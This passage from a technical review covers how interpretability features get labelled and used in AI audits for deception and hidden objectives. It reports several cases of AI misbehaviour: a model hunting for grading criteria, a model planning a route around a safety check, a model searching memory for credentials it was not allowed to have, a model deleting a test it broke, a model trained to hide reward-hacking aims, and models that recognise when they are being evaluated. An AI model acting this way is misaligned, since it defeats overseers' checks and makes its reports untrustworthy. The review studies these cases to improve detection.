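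Linear probes also did well. Golechha and Garriga-Alonso trained theirs on prompts that told a model to pretend to be dishonest, and the probes still reached an AUC above 0.95 in the game. Auditors can therefore look for deception without feature labels, although they need examples of the right behaviour to train a probe.

In *Transcoders for Investigating Deception in Language Models*, Lim, Leow and Chia (2026) selected features by their effects. A transcoder is similar to a sparse autoencoder, but it learns to predict the output of one part of a model from that part's input, which makes it easier to trace how features influence one another. They gave the small model Qwen3-4B a random string of characters, told it to keep the string hidden, and then asked for it. Starting from words such as "private" and "confidential" in the prompt, they traced connected features whose labels concerned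 negation, concealment or secrecy. They kept only the 112 features for which steering switched the model between revealing and withholding the string.

Ten of these features appeared in 55 to 95 per cent of the 100 prompts. Lowering all ten made the model reveal the string every time it had previously withheld it. Raising them made it withhold the string in 21 per cent of the cases where it had previously revealed it, but also made it reveal the string in 50 per cent of the cases where it had withheld it. If the features simply promoted secrecy, raising them should not have made the model reveal the string. Some of the changes may come from disruption, since Lim and colleagues tested only one large adjustment. They subtracted five times a feature's activation to lower it and added five times its activation to raise it.

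Lowering the features "secrets/confidentiality" and "obscuring information" together made the model reveal the string in 100 per cent of cases. Lowering control groups of other features from the same list of 112 did so in 45.8 per cent of cases on average. This is good evidence that the two features matter more than others on the list, but it doesn't show how they compare with unrelated features, because every feature on the list had already changed an output.

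This method largely avoids the mistake of choosing features by name, but it introduces a new label, "deception", which Lim and colleagues define as withholding available information on a user's explicit instructions. By that definition, a bank's chatbot that refuses to read out a customer's password is deceptive. Their "deception features" might therefore be useless for catching a model that invents a false answer, even if they are excellent for studying confidentiality. Nobody has compared their "secrets/confidentiality" feature with Gemma's feature 5665, so treating the two as counterparts because of their labels would also be a jingle fallacy.

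### Audits in which named features support a conclusion

Features have also helped auditors reach correct conclusions. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a model to exploit flaws in the systems that score answers during training, and to conceal that aim. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its aim, and three found it. Their methods included sparse autoencoders, attempts to provoke revealing behaviour, and searches of the training data. The exercise shows that features can be useful in an audit with a known right answer, but it doesn't isolate the contribution of labels. Because the model did have a hidden aim, the exercise also doesn't measure how often auditors would report one that didn't exist.

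Developers also use features to assess new models before release. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*, a 2025 report on the model's abilities and risks, compares an early version of the model with the final one on tests that tempt it to misbehave. Anthropic looked for the features whose activity had increased most. An automated system wrote most of the labels, and staff replaced some after inspecting the evidence. Several of the largest increases were in features with labels such as "fake or suspicious content" and "fictional content and entities", which suggested that the model had become better at recognising tests.

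Anthropic then checked whether this recognition affected the model's behaviour. It selected 10 features related to fakery, fiction or simulation, and built 4 more vectors without using feature labels, by subtracting the model's activity on one sentence from its activity on a contrasting one. In one pair, one sentence said the assistant was being tested and the other said it was having an ordinary conversation. Anthropic suppressed the 14 vectors one at a time while the model responded to 100 scenarios that tempted it to misbehave. Without suppression, the model mentioned being tested in over 80 per cent of the scenarios and misbehaved in none. Suppressing any of the vectors made it mention testing significantly less often, and suppressing some of them raised the rate of misbehaviour to as much as 8 or 9 per cent.

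As a control, Anthropic steered along ten random features at the same strength as the chosen ones. The model then mentioned testing somewhat less often but never misbehaved. This is good evidence that the misbehaviour seen with the chosen features did not come merely from disturbing the model. The effect of the chosen features varied by test, however, with misbehaviour rising to only a few per cent in scenarios about sabotaging research and staying at zero in scenarios about financial crime.

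Using random features as controls can't show that the labels are right. The "fake or suspicious content" feature also promotes the word "fraud", so suppressing it might make the model less alert to wrongdoing rather than less aware of being tested. Anthropic considers a similar objection, that some vectors may combine awareness of tests with ethical behaviour, and thinks it unlikely because neither the evidence for the features nor the contrasting sentences concern good or bad conduct. The four vectors built from those sentences better address doubts about the labels, because they don't depend on anyone's interpretation of a feature. But the random controls matched the strength of only the features, not of these four vectors.

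Anthropic did not choose a feature with the handwritten label "Sexual/NSFW roleplay" for the experiment, although it increased more than any other feature on the financial-crime test and ranked in the top ten on two others, about blackmail and research sabotage. Sexual content would be unexpected in these tests, so the feature may respond to something broader, such as staged scenarios in general. If so, Anthropic left a relevant feature out of the experiment because of its label.

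In the card, Anthropic also argues that the model was probably not trying to fool its evaluators, partly because comparing the two versions turned up no features related to deception or secrecy. It adds that the experiments are "far from airtight" and do not rule out strategic deception. That caution is justified, because the comparison looked for the features whose activity had changed most. It would have missed a deception feature that was equally active in both versions, or one with an unexpected label. Anthropic's other evidence was that when it suppressed the model's awareness of tests, the model mostly went along with harmful requests and did not pursue aims of its own.

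A feature that changes a model's behaviour when steered may still be poor at detecting misbehaviour. Across 1,000 responses from an earlier version of Sonnet 4.5, the activity of four of the features predicted misbehaviour only slightly better than chance. *Among Us* reported the opposite result, with two features that detected lies but could not be used to reduce them.

### Alarms, silences and a feature with two effects

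The later system card for Claude Mythos Preview describes a monitoring system that relies less on labels. Anthropic chose most of the system's features by comparing activations on pairs of texts with and without a concept such as deception or unsafe behaviour. During training, the system flagged transcripts on which a feature's highest activation was in the top 1 per cent, relative to a reference set. Claude then grouped the flagged transcripts, and Anthropic discarded groups in which the model was merely reading about the concept or writing fiction that involved it, which removed the false alarms that jingle would otherwise produce. People reviewed the most worrying of the remaining groups.

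Some of the alarms pointed to real problems. A "strategic manipulation" feature was active while the model searched a computer's files for the grading criteria for a task, which it eventually found. But an alarm can show what an action involves without showing how the model regards it. In another case, a safety check stopped the model from writing a dangerous setting into a script, and the model planned a way around the check. Features for secrecy and policy violations were active. Descriptions from a second Anthropic tool, a model trained to describe activity vectors in words, suggested that the audited model considered the workaround legitimate. The "secrecy" label was therefore not enough for an auditor to conclude that the model had guilty intent.

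Anthropic interprets the absence of active features differently in two cases. In the first, the model had instructions not to read certain records, but it wrote an overly broad search and saw the answer to its task. No worrying features were active when it wrote the search, which Anthropic takes as a sign that the mistake was genuine. Features for cheating became active only after the answer appeared. In the second case, the model deleted a test file that it had broken. The verbal descriptions referred to grading on about 10 per cent of tokens, but no feature for awareness of being graded was active. Anthropic attributes this to the dictionary, which may have been too small to learn such a feature.

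Both readings are reasonable, but they depend on different values of s. The first requires that the features would have been active if the search had been deliberate. Related features became active moments later, which supports this, though features for exploiting a leaked answer need not be active while a model plans to obtain one. In the second case, another method picked up what the features missed. Anthropic warns that this method can also invent details, so it too needs checking. Without its descriptions, the inactive features in the second case would have looked the same as those in the first.

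In one session, the model searched a computer's memory for login credentials it was not supposed to have, and a feature labelled "unsafe and risky code" was active. Steering the feature down reduced the searching, as the label would suggest, and the model went about its task by ordinary means. Surprisingly, steering it strongly up also reduced the searching, because the model stopped, called the task unsafe and refused. In some other settings, a moderate increase led to more misbehaviour and a larger one led to refusals.

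Anthropic suggests that such features represent both the forbidden action and its badness, so that a small increase makes the action more salient and a large one triggers a refusal. The ten emotion vectors most similar to the feature all represented negative emotions, which fits this account, although the highest cosine similarity was only 0.13. Whatever the explanation, the label does not predict the direction of the effect. An auditor who increased an "unsafe code" feature and saw safer behaviour might wrongly conclude that the label was false.

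### Deception features and reports of experience

The direction of an effect is central to the argument Berg, de Lucena and Rosenblatt (2025) make in *Large Language Models Report Subjective Experience Under Self-Referential Processing*. They told Llama 3.3 70B to keep its attention on its own focusing, then asked whether it was conscious at that moment. Meanwhile, they steered the model using features with labels such as "acts of deception and dishonesty" and "the assistant is actively roleplaying a character or persona". In each trial, they suppressed or amplified two to four of these features together. The model said it was conscious in 96 per cent of the 50 trials with the features suppressed and 16 per cent of the 50 trials with them amplified.

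Berg and colleagues argue that if the model's claims of experience were role-play, amplifying features for role-play and deception should have made those claims more common. It made them less common, so they suggest that the model may be role-playing when it denies having experience. They do not claim that the model is conscious.

The argument assumes the labels are right in the strong sense that the features govern whether the model itself is being deceptive, and that raising them makes it more so. In a different model, the "unsafe and risky code" feature shows that the second assumption can fail. There is also contrary evidence from the same model. One of the features was labeled "tactical deception and misdirection methods". DeLeeuw and colleagues, who also used Goodfire's dictionary for Llama 3.3 70B, studied a feature with the same label. It is probably the same feature, though a shared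 label alone doesn't prove it. In the snails-and-slugs game, suppressing that feature did not make the model honest about something as simple as its own role.

To show that the features affect honesty in general, Berg and colleagues ran the same steering on TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions. The model scored 0.44 with the features suppressed and 0.20 with them amplified. Steering affected accuracy, but the wrong answers were not necessarily lies. The model may have been mistaken when it repeated a popular myth, or strong steering may have made it perform badly. The main text gives no score without steering, so a reader can't tell whether suppression improved the answers or amplification made them worse.

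Other checks support their case. The model made no claims of experience under either kind of steering after three prompts that did not direct its attention to itself, so the features do not simply make it say yes or no. Steering also had little effect on whether the model would produce violent, sexual or otherwise disfavoured content, which is evidence that it did not weaken the model's safety training in general.

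The main text reports no test with random features, so it's unclear how much of the effect is specific to deception and role-play. A high rate of claims under suppression is also not surprising in itself, because the same prompt, followed by a differently worded question, led seven other models to report experience in 66 to 100 per cent of trials without any steering. If unrelated features changed Llama's answers just as much, we would learn little about deception from the experiment. Otherwise, the deception and role-play features would clearly matter for reports of experience, but whether the denials are dishonest would still depend on what those features represent.

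## How can features be labelled, and labels used, with fewer errors?

Explainers usually write each label in a single pass. Researchers may score the label afterwards but rarely use the score to improve the explainer, as He and colleagues point out. Some newer procedures test a label on new text before accepting it, and others start from evidence other than passages. Procedures that test labels tend to make them narrower, which reduces the risk of jingle but can increase the risk of jangle.

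### Explainers that test their guesses

In *SAGE*, published in November 2025, the explainer is an agent that runs experiments. GPT-5 reads the ten passages that activate a feature most strongly and proposes several hypotheses about what activates it. For each hypothesis, it writes a short text that should activate the feature, runs the text through the model being studied and measures the feature's activation. It then accepts, rejects or refines the hypothesis, or tries a different text. Once it has settled every hypothesis, it combines the accepted ones into a label.

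Neuronpedia described one feature of the small model Qwen3-4B as English negative contractions using "n't". SAGE tried "won't" and "don't", but neither activated the feature, so it narrowed the label to "can't". A feature of Gemma 2 2B responds to locks in computer code, which stop two processes from changing the same data at once. SAGE tested this feature on "He turned the lock on the door", found that it did not activate, and added a note to the label excluding ordinary uses of "lock". Readers of the new label are unlikely to confuse the feature with one for door locks.

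SAGE can also accept several hypotheses for one feature. Its label for another Qwen feature covers both "amnesty" and a group of similarly spelled words, including "Darmstadt", "hamstring" and "Armstrong". An analyst who saw only the "amnesty" part of that label could easily equate the feature with one that responds only to amnesties.

The trial covered 120 features from three models and compared SAGE with single-pass labels that GPT-5 wrote from the same passages. To measure generative accuracy, a language model writes new sentences from the label alone, and the score is the share of them that activate the feature to at least half of its earlier maximum. Averaged over the twelve layers in the trial, this score was 0.59 for SAGE and 0.30 for the single-pass labels. The simulation scores were closer, at 0.71 for SAGE and 0.64 for the single-pass labels. SAGE's advantage is probably larger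 on generative accuracy partly because SAGE selects its labels by a very similar test.

Generative accuracy also fails to detect labels that are too narrow. If the Qwen feature had been active on every "n't" contraction, the label "can't" would still have scored 1.00, because every sentence containing "can't" would have activated the feature. Simulation on fresh passages would reveal the mistake, because the judge would predict no activity on "won't" when the feature was in fact active. The two scores are therefore more useful together.

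SAGE's labels could make jangle more likely because they are long and detailed. The label for the "can't" feature, for example, also mentions punctuation, line breaks and "occasional spillover". Two runs on matching features might pick out different details, and a reader might then think the features are different. *SAGE* criticises single-pass labelling because different explainers often give divergent labels for one feature, but it doesn't measure whether separate runs of SAGE agree.

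SAGE keeps its test texts, so an analyst who suspects that two features match could run both features on the texts from both sets of tests and compare their activations, with no further calls to an explainer. The labelling itself takes about 26,500 tokens per round of testing, so one round for each feature in a dictionary of 16,384 would take some 430 million tokens. SAGE is therefore better suited to the few features on which a conclusion depends.

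### Explainers trained on activations

He and colleagues do the testing during the explainer's training, so that the trained explainer can write a label in one pass. Their explainer, SAEExplainer (June 2026), starts as a copy of the model under study, or of a version of it trained to follow instructions. They insert the feature's decoder direction into the explainer's own activity at a placeholder in the prompt, and give it no passages to read.

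The explainer first learns to imitate Neuronpedia's labels. It then writes six candidate labels for each of several thousand new features, and another language model writes four texts to fit each candidate. A candidate's score is the feature's highest activation on any of those four texts. Further training teaches the explainer to prefer the best candidate to a plausible one that scored at least 15 per cent lower. A second round repeats this with the improved explainer.

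For one Llama feature, the label after imitation alone was "references to naval ships and their specifications", and none of the sentences written from it activated the feature strongly. After the first round, the label was about shipbuilding and naval history, and 80 per cent of the sentences written from it activated the feature strongly. After the second, the label was about building and commissioning ships, particularly for the Royal Navy, and all of the sentences did.

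The same training changed the label of the Gemma feature described earlier from "web development" to Dart, and that of the Llama feature from "third-person singular verbs" to film titles containing "Hates". A text written from each new label activated the feature more strongly than any passage in Neuronpedia's records. The Gemma feature reached 135.5, compared with a recorded maximum of 80.6, and the Llama feature reached 12.4, compared with 3.0. Across 300 features from one Llama layer, labels produced by this training had a generative accuracy of 58.4 per cent, compared with 33.9 per cent for Neuronpedia's default labels and about 54 per cent for labels by GPT-5.

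Jingle should become less common, since SAEExplainer also gave similar labels to features with dissimilar directions far less often. Jangle may become less common too, but the evidence is a single pair of features that He and colleagues chose as an illustration. The two features have similar directions. Neuronpedia's labels for them were "Phrases indicating possession or ownership" and "Instances of the word 'have' in various forms and contexts". SAEExplainer labelled them as instances of the verb "has" and instances of the verb "have", which makes the connection much easier to see.

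The training score does not reliably penalise labels that are too broad or too narrow. It uses only the best of four texts, so a broad label can still do well. If 30 per cent of the texts that fit a label activate the feature, at least one of four will do so 1 − 0.7⁴, or 76 per cent, of the time. A label that covers only part of what activates the feature also loses no points. He and colleagues found signs of this second problem when they increased the number of candidates per feature from two to ten. Generative accuracy rose, but the labels became worse descriptions of the feature's effect on the model's output. They suggest that having more candidates favours labels about particular trigger words over labels that capture the feature's wider meaning.

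### Labels from human tags

Both of these methods rely on language models to find the words. *Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) takes labels from people instead. Users of Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer forums, tag their posts with topics such as "baseball". Jørgensen and Hansen ran posts from eleven forums through Gemma 2 9B and looked for features that were active on posts with a given tag.

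A feature counts as detecting a post if it is active on more than a share τ of the post's tokens. For each pair of a feature and a tag, let TP be the number of tagged posts that the feature detects, FN the number of tagged posts that it misses, and FP the number of untagged posts that it detects. The match score is

match = max over τ of 2TP / (2TP + c·FP + FN), where c = π(1 − π₀) / (π₀(1 − π))

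Here π is the share of posts with the tag, and π₀ is a constant that Jørgensen and Hansen set to 0.001. With c = 1 this would be the ordinary F1 score, a common measure of classifier accuracy. The factor c makes scores comparable between rare and common tags. Because π₀ is low, false detections lower the score a lot, so a feature scores well only if it activates mostly on posts that are mainly about the topic.

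Suppose 100 of 10,000 posts have the tag "baseball", so π is 0.01 and c is about 10. A feature that detects 80 of them and 20 other posts scores 160 / (160 + 202 + 20), or 0.42. Four narrower features that each detect 25 baseball posts and nothing else would each score 50 / (50 + 75), or 0.40, almost as much as the feature that detects most of the baseball posts.

All five features could therefore get the label "baseball", because a fixed list of tags includes narrower terms only if users happened to create them. The list makes jingle more likely but should reduce jangle. If matching features in two dictionaries are active on the same posts, they will tend to get the same tag, since no explainer paraphrases it. However, the method leaves most features without a label, because Jørgensen and Hansen keep only tags with at least 50 posts, drop features that seem unlikely to steer the model, and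 retain the best 50 pairs.

They tested the labels by steering with the features on AxBench, a benchmark that takes the harmonic mean of the same three ratings as Wang and colleagues' steering score. A 2025 study had found that sparse autoencoders did worse on AxBench than even simple alternatives. With tags from several of the forums, steering worked about as well as the benchmark's results for LoRA, a method that trains a small set of extra weights. It worked better than steering with 100 randomly chosen features and their Neuronpedia labels, but worse than asking the model to include the topic.

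It is unclear how much of this improvement comes from better labels. Jørgensen and Hansen compared the best matches with random features, and the best matches also steered better when both groups kept their original Neuronpedia labels. They also chose a steering strength for each feature, whereas the earlier study used one strength for all. The results show that matching features to tags is a good way to find features that steer, but they are weaker evidence that a tag describes its feature better than a sentence would.

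### Labels from what a feature does

*Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh et al., 2025) proposed giving the explainer evidence about the model's output as well as passages, so that labels also describe a feature's effects. Such evidence includes the list of tokens that the feature's decoder direction promotes. EleutherAI's explainer needed this list to label the feature for "her" and "she".

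They also devised two scores, which He and colleagues adopted. For the input score, a language model writes five texts that should activate the feature and five that should not, and the label passes if the average activation is higher on the first five. For the output score, researchers steer the model with the feature and with two random features. A judge then picks which of the three sets of output fits the label, so guessing would succeed a third of the time. These are the pass rates for 300 features from layer 15 of Llama 3.1 8B:

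| Labels written by | Input score | Output score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini (Neuronpedia's default) | 49.0% | 69.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 61.3% | 71.7% |
| GPT-5 | 63.3% | 70.0% |
| SAEExplainer | 68.0% | 76.0% |

Training on activations raised scores on the input test by 19 points over the default labels, but raised scores on the output test by less than 7. In layer 22 of the larger Gemma 2 27B, no method produced labels that passed the output test for more than 40 per cent of features, which is close to the rate expected from guessing.

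Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, calculate two lists of tokens for each feature from the weights alone, without passages or an explainer. One is the familiar list of tokens that the feature's decoder direction promotes. The other lists tokens that should activate the feature, found by comparing its encoder weights with the vectors that represent tokens on input. A feature passes their test of having a clear token meaning if its top ten tokens have similar spellings, the model represents them by similar vectors, and a few tokens dominate the list. For example, one feature in layer 27 of Gemma 2 9B promotes "your" and its equivalents in several languages.

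To check that the output lists describe real effects, Liu and Deng zeroed features that had passed, one at a time. In 88 to 100 per cent of cases, depending on the layer, this changed the score of the feature's top token more than zeroing a comparable feature that had not passed.

About a quarter of the features in two Gemma 2 models passed the output-side test. Liu and Deng set each cut-off at the median of one layer, so this fraction does not estimate how many features have a meaning. Some features also have important effects on attention, the mechanism by which a model draws on earlier parts of the text. These effects involve no particular token, so no list of words would describe them.

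The results for Llama 3.1 8B show the risk of relying on the output list alone. Almost no features in its earliest layers passed on the output side, but many passed on the input side. In the last layers, over half passed on the output side and very few on the input side. Gemma does not show this split, probably because it uses the same vectors to represent input tokens and to predict output tokens.

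Keeping two labels for each feature, one for what activates it and one for what it promotes, would prevent a common form of jingle. An auditor could no longer mistake a feature that is active on text about secrecy for one that makes the model secretive just because both are labelled "secrecy". Calculating the list of words a feature promotes from the model's weights also removes one cause of jangle, since the same weights always give the same list, whichever explainer or passages are used. But two features can promote similar words and be active in different places, as with Zhang and Wang's features for "the" and for possessives. Even a coherent list can leave the direction of a feature's effect unclear. Another Gemma feature promotes "trusted" and "Trust" but also "distrust" and "mistrust", so the label "trust" would identify little more than its subject.

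### Natural language autoencoders

A more radical option is to skip the dictionary and turn the activity vector itself into text. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, describe Anthropic's method for this, which also supplied the verbal descriptions in the Claude Mythos Preview audit. It uses two copies of the model. The first, the verbaliser, receives an activity vector and writes a few short paragraphs about it. The second, the reconstructor, receives only this text and tries to recover the vector. Training rewards the pair for accurate reconstruction, measured by

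variance explained = 1 − E‖h − ĥ‖² / E‖h − h̄‖²

Here h is the activity vector, ĥ the reconstruction and h̄ the average vector. A score of 1 means the reconstruction is perfect, and 0 means it is no better than always answering with the average. Initial training on summaries of texts written by Claude brings the copies' score to 0.3 or 0.4, and further training raises it to between 0.6 and 0.8.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tried the method on a model of the kind that Marks, Treutlein and colleagues had built, whose hidden objective is to exploit flaws in the systems that score its answers. An auditing agent that could read the explanations discovered this objective without access to the training data. A sparse autoencoder did not reliably help. It had features for individual habits, such as adding chocolate to recipes, but none for the objective that connected them. However, when the explanations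 came from a later layer, they mentioned the habits but never the objective.

Many statements in the explanations are false, and training did not make false statements less frequent. For example, given a passage about Korean historical records, the verbaliser named a chronicle that the passage does not mention. Statements were true more often if they described the general theme rather than details, or if they recurred on neighbouring tokens. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore advise readers to look for themes and repetition. The researchers could check only statements about the input text, so nobody knows how accurate the statements about the model's own reasoning are.

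Free text removes some opportunities for error. Without a list of labelled features, no two features can share an entry, and nobody has to match one list's entries with another's. But an auditor with thousands of explanations still has to decide which of them concern the same thing, usually from their wording alone.

Both fallacies can recur when an auditor interprets explanations. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used a language model to grade explanations for signs that Claude suspected it was being tested. The main difficulty was that an explanation may mention evaluation without referring to a test of Claude. For example, "a safety evaluation context" counted, but "careful evaluation of multiple sources" did not. An auditor who only searched for "evaluation" would commit the jingle fallacy. The language model's grades matched human judgement on 97 per cent of 186 explanations, so careful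 reading can largely avoid this error.

Jangle is harder to control. The verbaliser samples its words at random, so the same vector can get a different explanation each time, and a search for a fixed phrase will miss paraphrases. A word's absence from an explanation is also weak evidence that the concept is absent. In one test, Claude wrote that it suspected it was being evaluated, but the explanations for tokens right beside that remark did not mention the suspicion.

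The reconstructor might help with jangle. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that paraphrasing an explanation, shuffling its points or translating it into French made the reconstruction only slightly worse. An auditor could therefore give the reconstructor two differently worded explanations and compare the resulting vectors. If the vectors were nearly identical, the explanations would probably differ only in wording. This use of the reconstructor would be new and would need testing on pairs of explanations known to match.

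The method can also produce labels for ordinary features. In a small trial with 40 features of Gemma 3 27B, an explainer wrote labels from the verbaliser's accounts of each feature's five strongest passages. These labels had detection and fuzzing scores close to chance, but so did labels written from the passages themselves, so the trial provides little evidence about which method is better. For one feature, the label based on the verbaliser's accounts was about online shop listings in general, while the label based on the passages was about one particular online shop. An analyst could easily have taken these for labels of two different features. Another problem is that an activity vector combines the contributions of many active features, so an explanation of it may concern a feature other than the one being labelled.

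Anthropic now relies more than it used to on tools that turn a model's activity into text. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) explains that Anthropic's interpretability team has moved away from its long-term aim of decomposing models into components and fully describing how they work, and now gives more weight to research that can help with safety within about 18 months. One reason is that newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, which makes it harder to catch misbehaviour by reading what they write. Anthropic already runs monitors based on these tools, but according to Lindsey, the tools are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

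### Good practice for people who use labels

Most people who rely on labels did not write them and can't redo them, but they can avoid many errors by choosing, citing and comparing features carefully.

A citation should give the model, layer, dictionary and feature number along with the label, since by McCann's count "plural nouns" alone could mean any of 101 features. McCann and colleagues do this consistently. For example, they identify their Dart feature as number 1943 in the Gemma Scope dictionary of 16,384 features for layer 31 of Gemma 2 9B. The number is useless if the other details are wrong. An appendix to *SAGE* gives the number 148551 both for a feature of Qwen3-4B and for one in a Gemma dictionary with only about 16,000 features, so nobody can look up the second feature.

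Anyone who copies a label into a table or diagram should copy its qualifying notes too. The notes by Marks and colleagues revealed that their "plural nouns" features differed, and SAGE's exceptions serve a similar purpose. Given the evidence on outputs, a note should also record whether the label describes what activates the feature or what the feature promotes.

Searching labels should not be the only way to find features. In *Beyond the Black Box*, Tatsat and Shater (2026) built a monitor for AI agents at the bank Barclays. They started with recorded tasks in which they knew at each step whether the agent needed an outside tool, such as a database search. They selected the features that best separated the steps that needed a tool from those that didn't, and only then had a language model label a few of them. This method can find a feature with an unexpected label, which a search for "tool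 use" would miss.

This method can pick out features that respond to typical wording rather than to the behaviour itself, as happened with the "reasoning" features that responded to phrases such as "Let's break down". The known cases should therefore include some where only the wording is present and some where only the behaviour is. Tatsat and Shater also found that a probe on the raw activity was better at predicting whether a tool was needed than a probe that used features. They kept the features because people can inspect them, which is a good reason only if the labels are accurate.

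Because the identity criteria can give conflicting results, anyone who writes that two features are the same, or different, should name the criterion and the texts used to compare them. Others can check a claim such as "the two features have an activation similarity of 0.92 on news articles", unlike "both models have a deception feature". When a label might fit several similar features, a discrimination score or a test on close negatives, like those of Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi, would add useful evidence.

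Finally, a report should state separately how stable its scores, labels and features are. Van der Ben and colleagues recommend repeating label scores over several draws of passages, but this does not test whether the label itself stays the same. When He and colleagues trained their explainer with four random seeds, its generative accuracy stayed between 39.8 and 41.9 per cent, but similar scores do not show that the four versions wrote the same labels. The feature may also be unstable, so it helps to report how many other training runs contain a matching feature, as Gerasimov and colleagues did for GPT-2.
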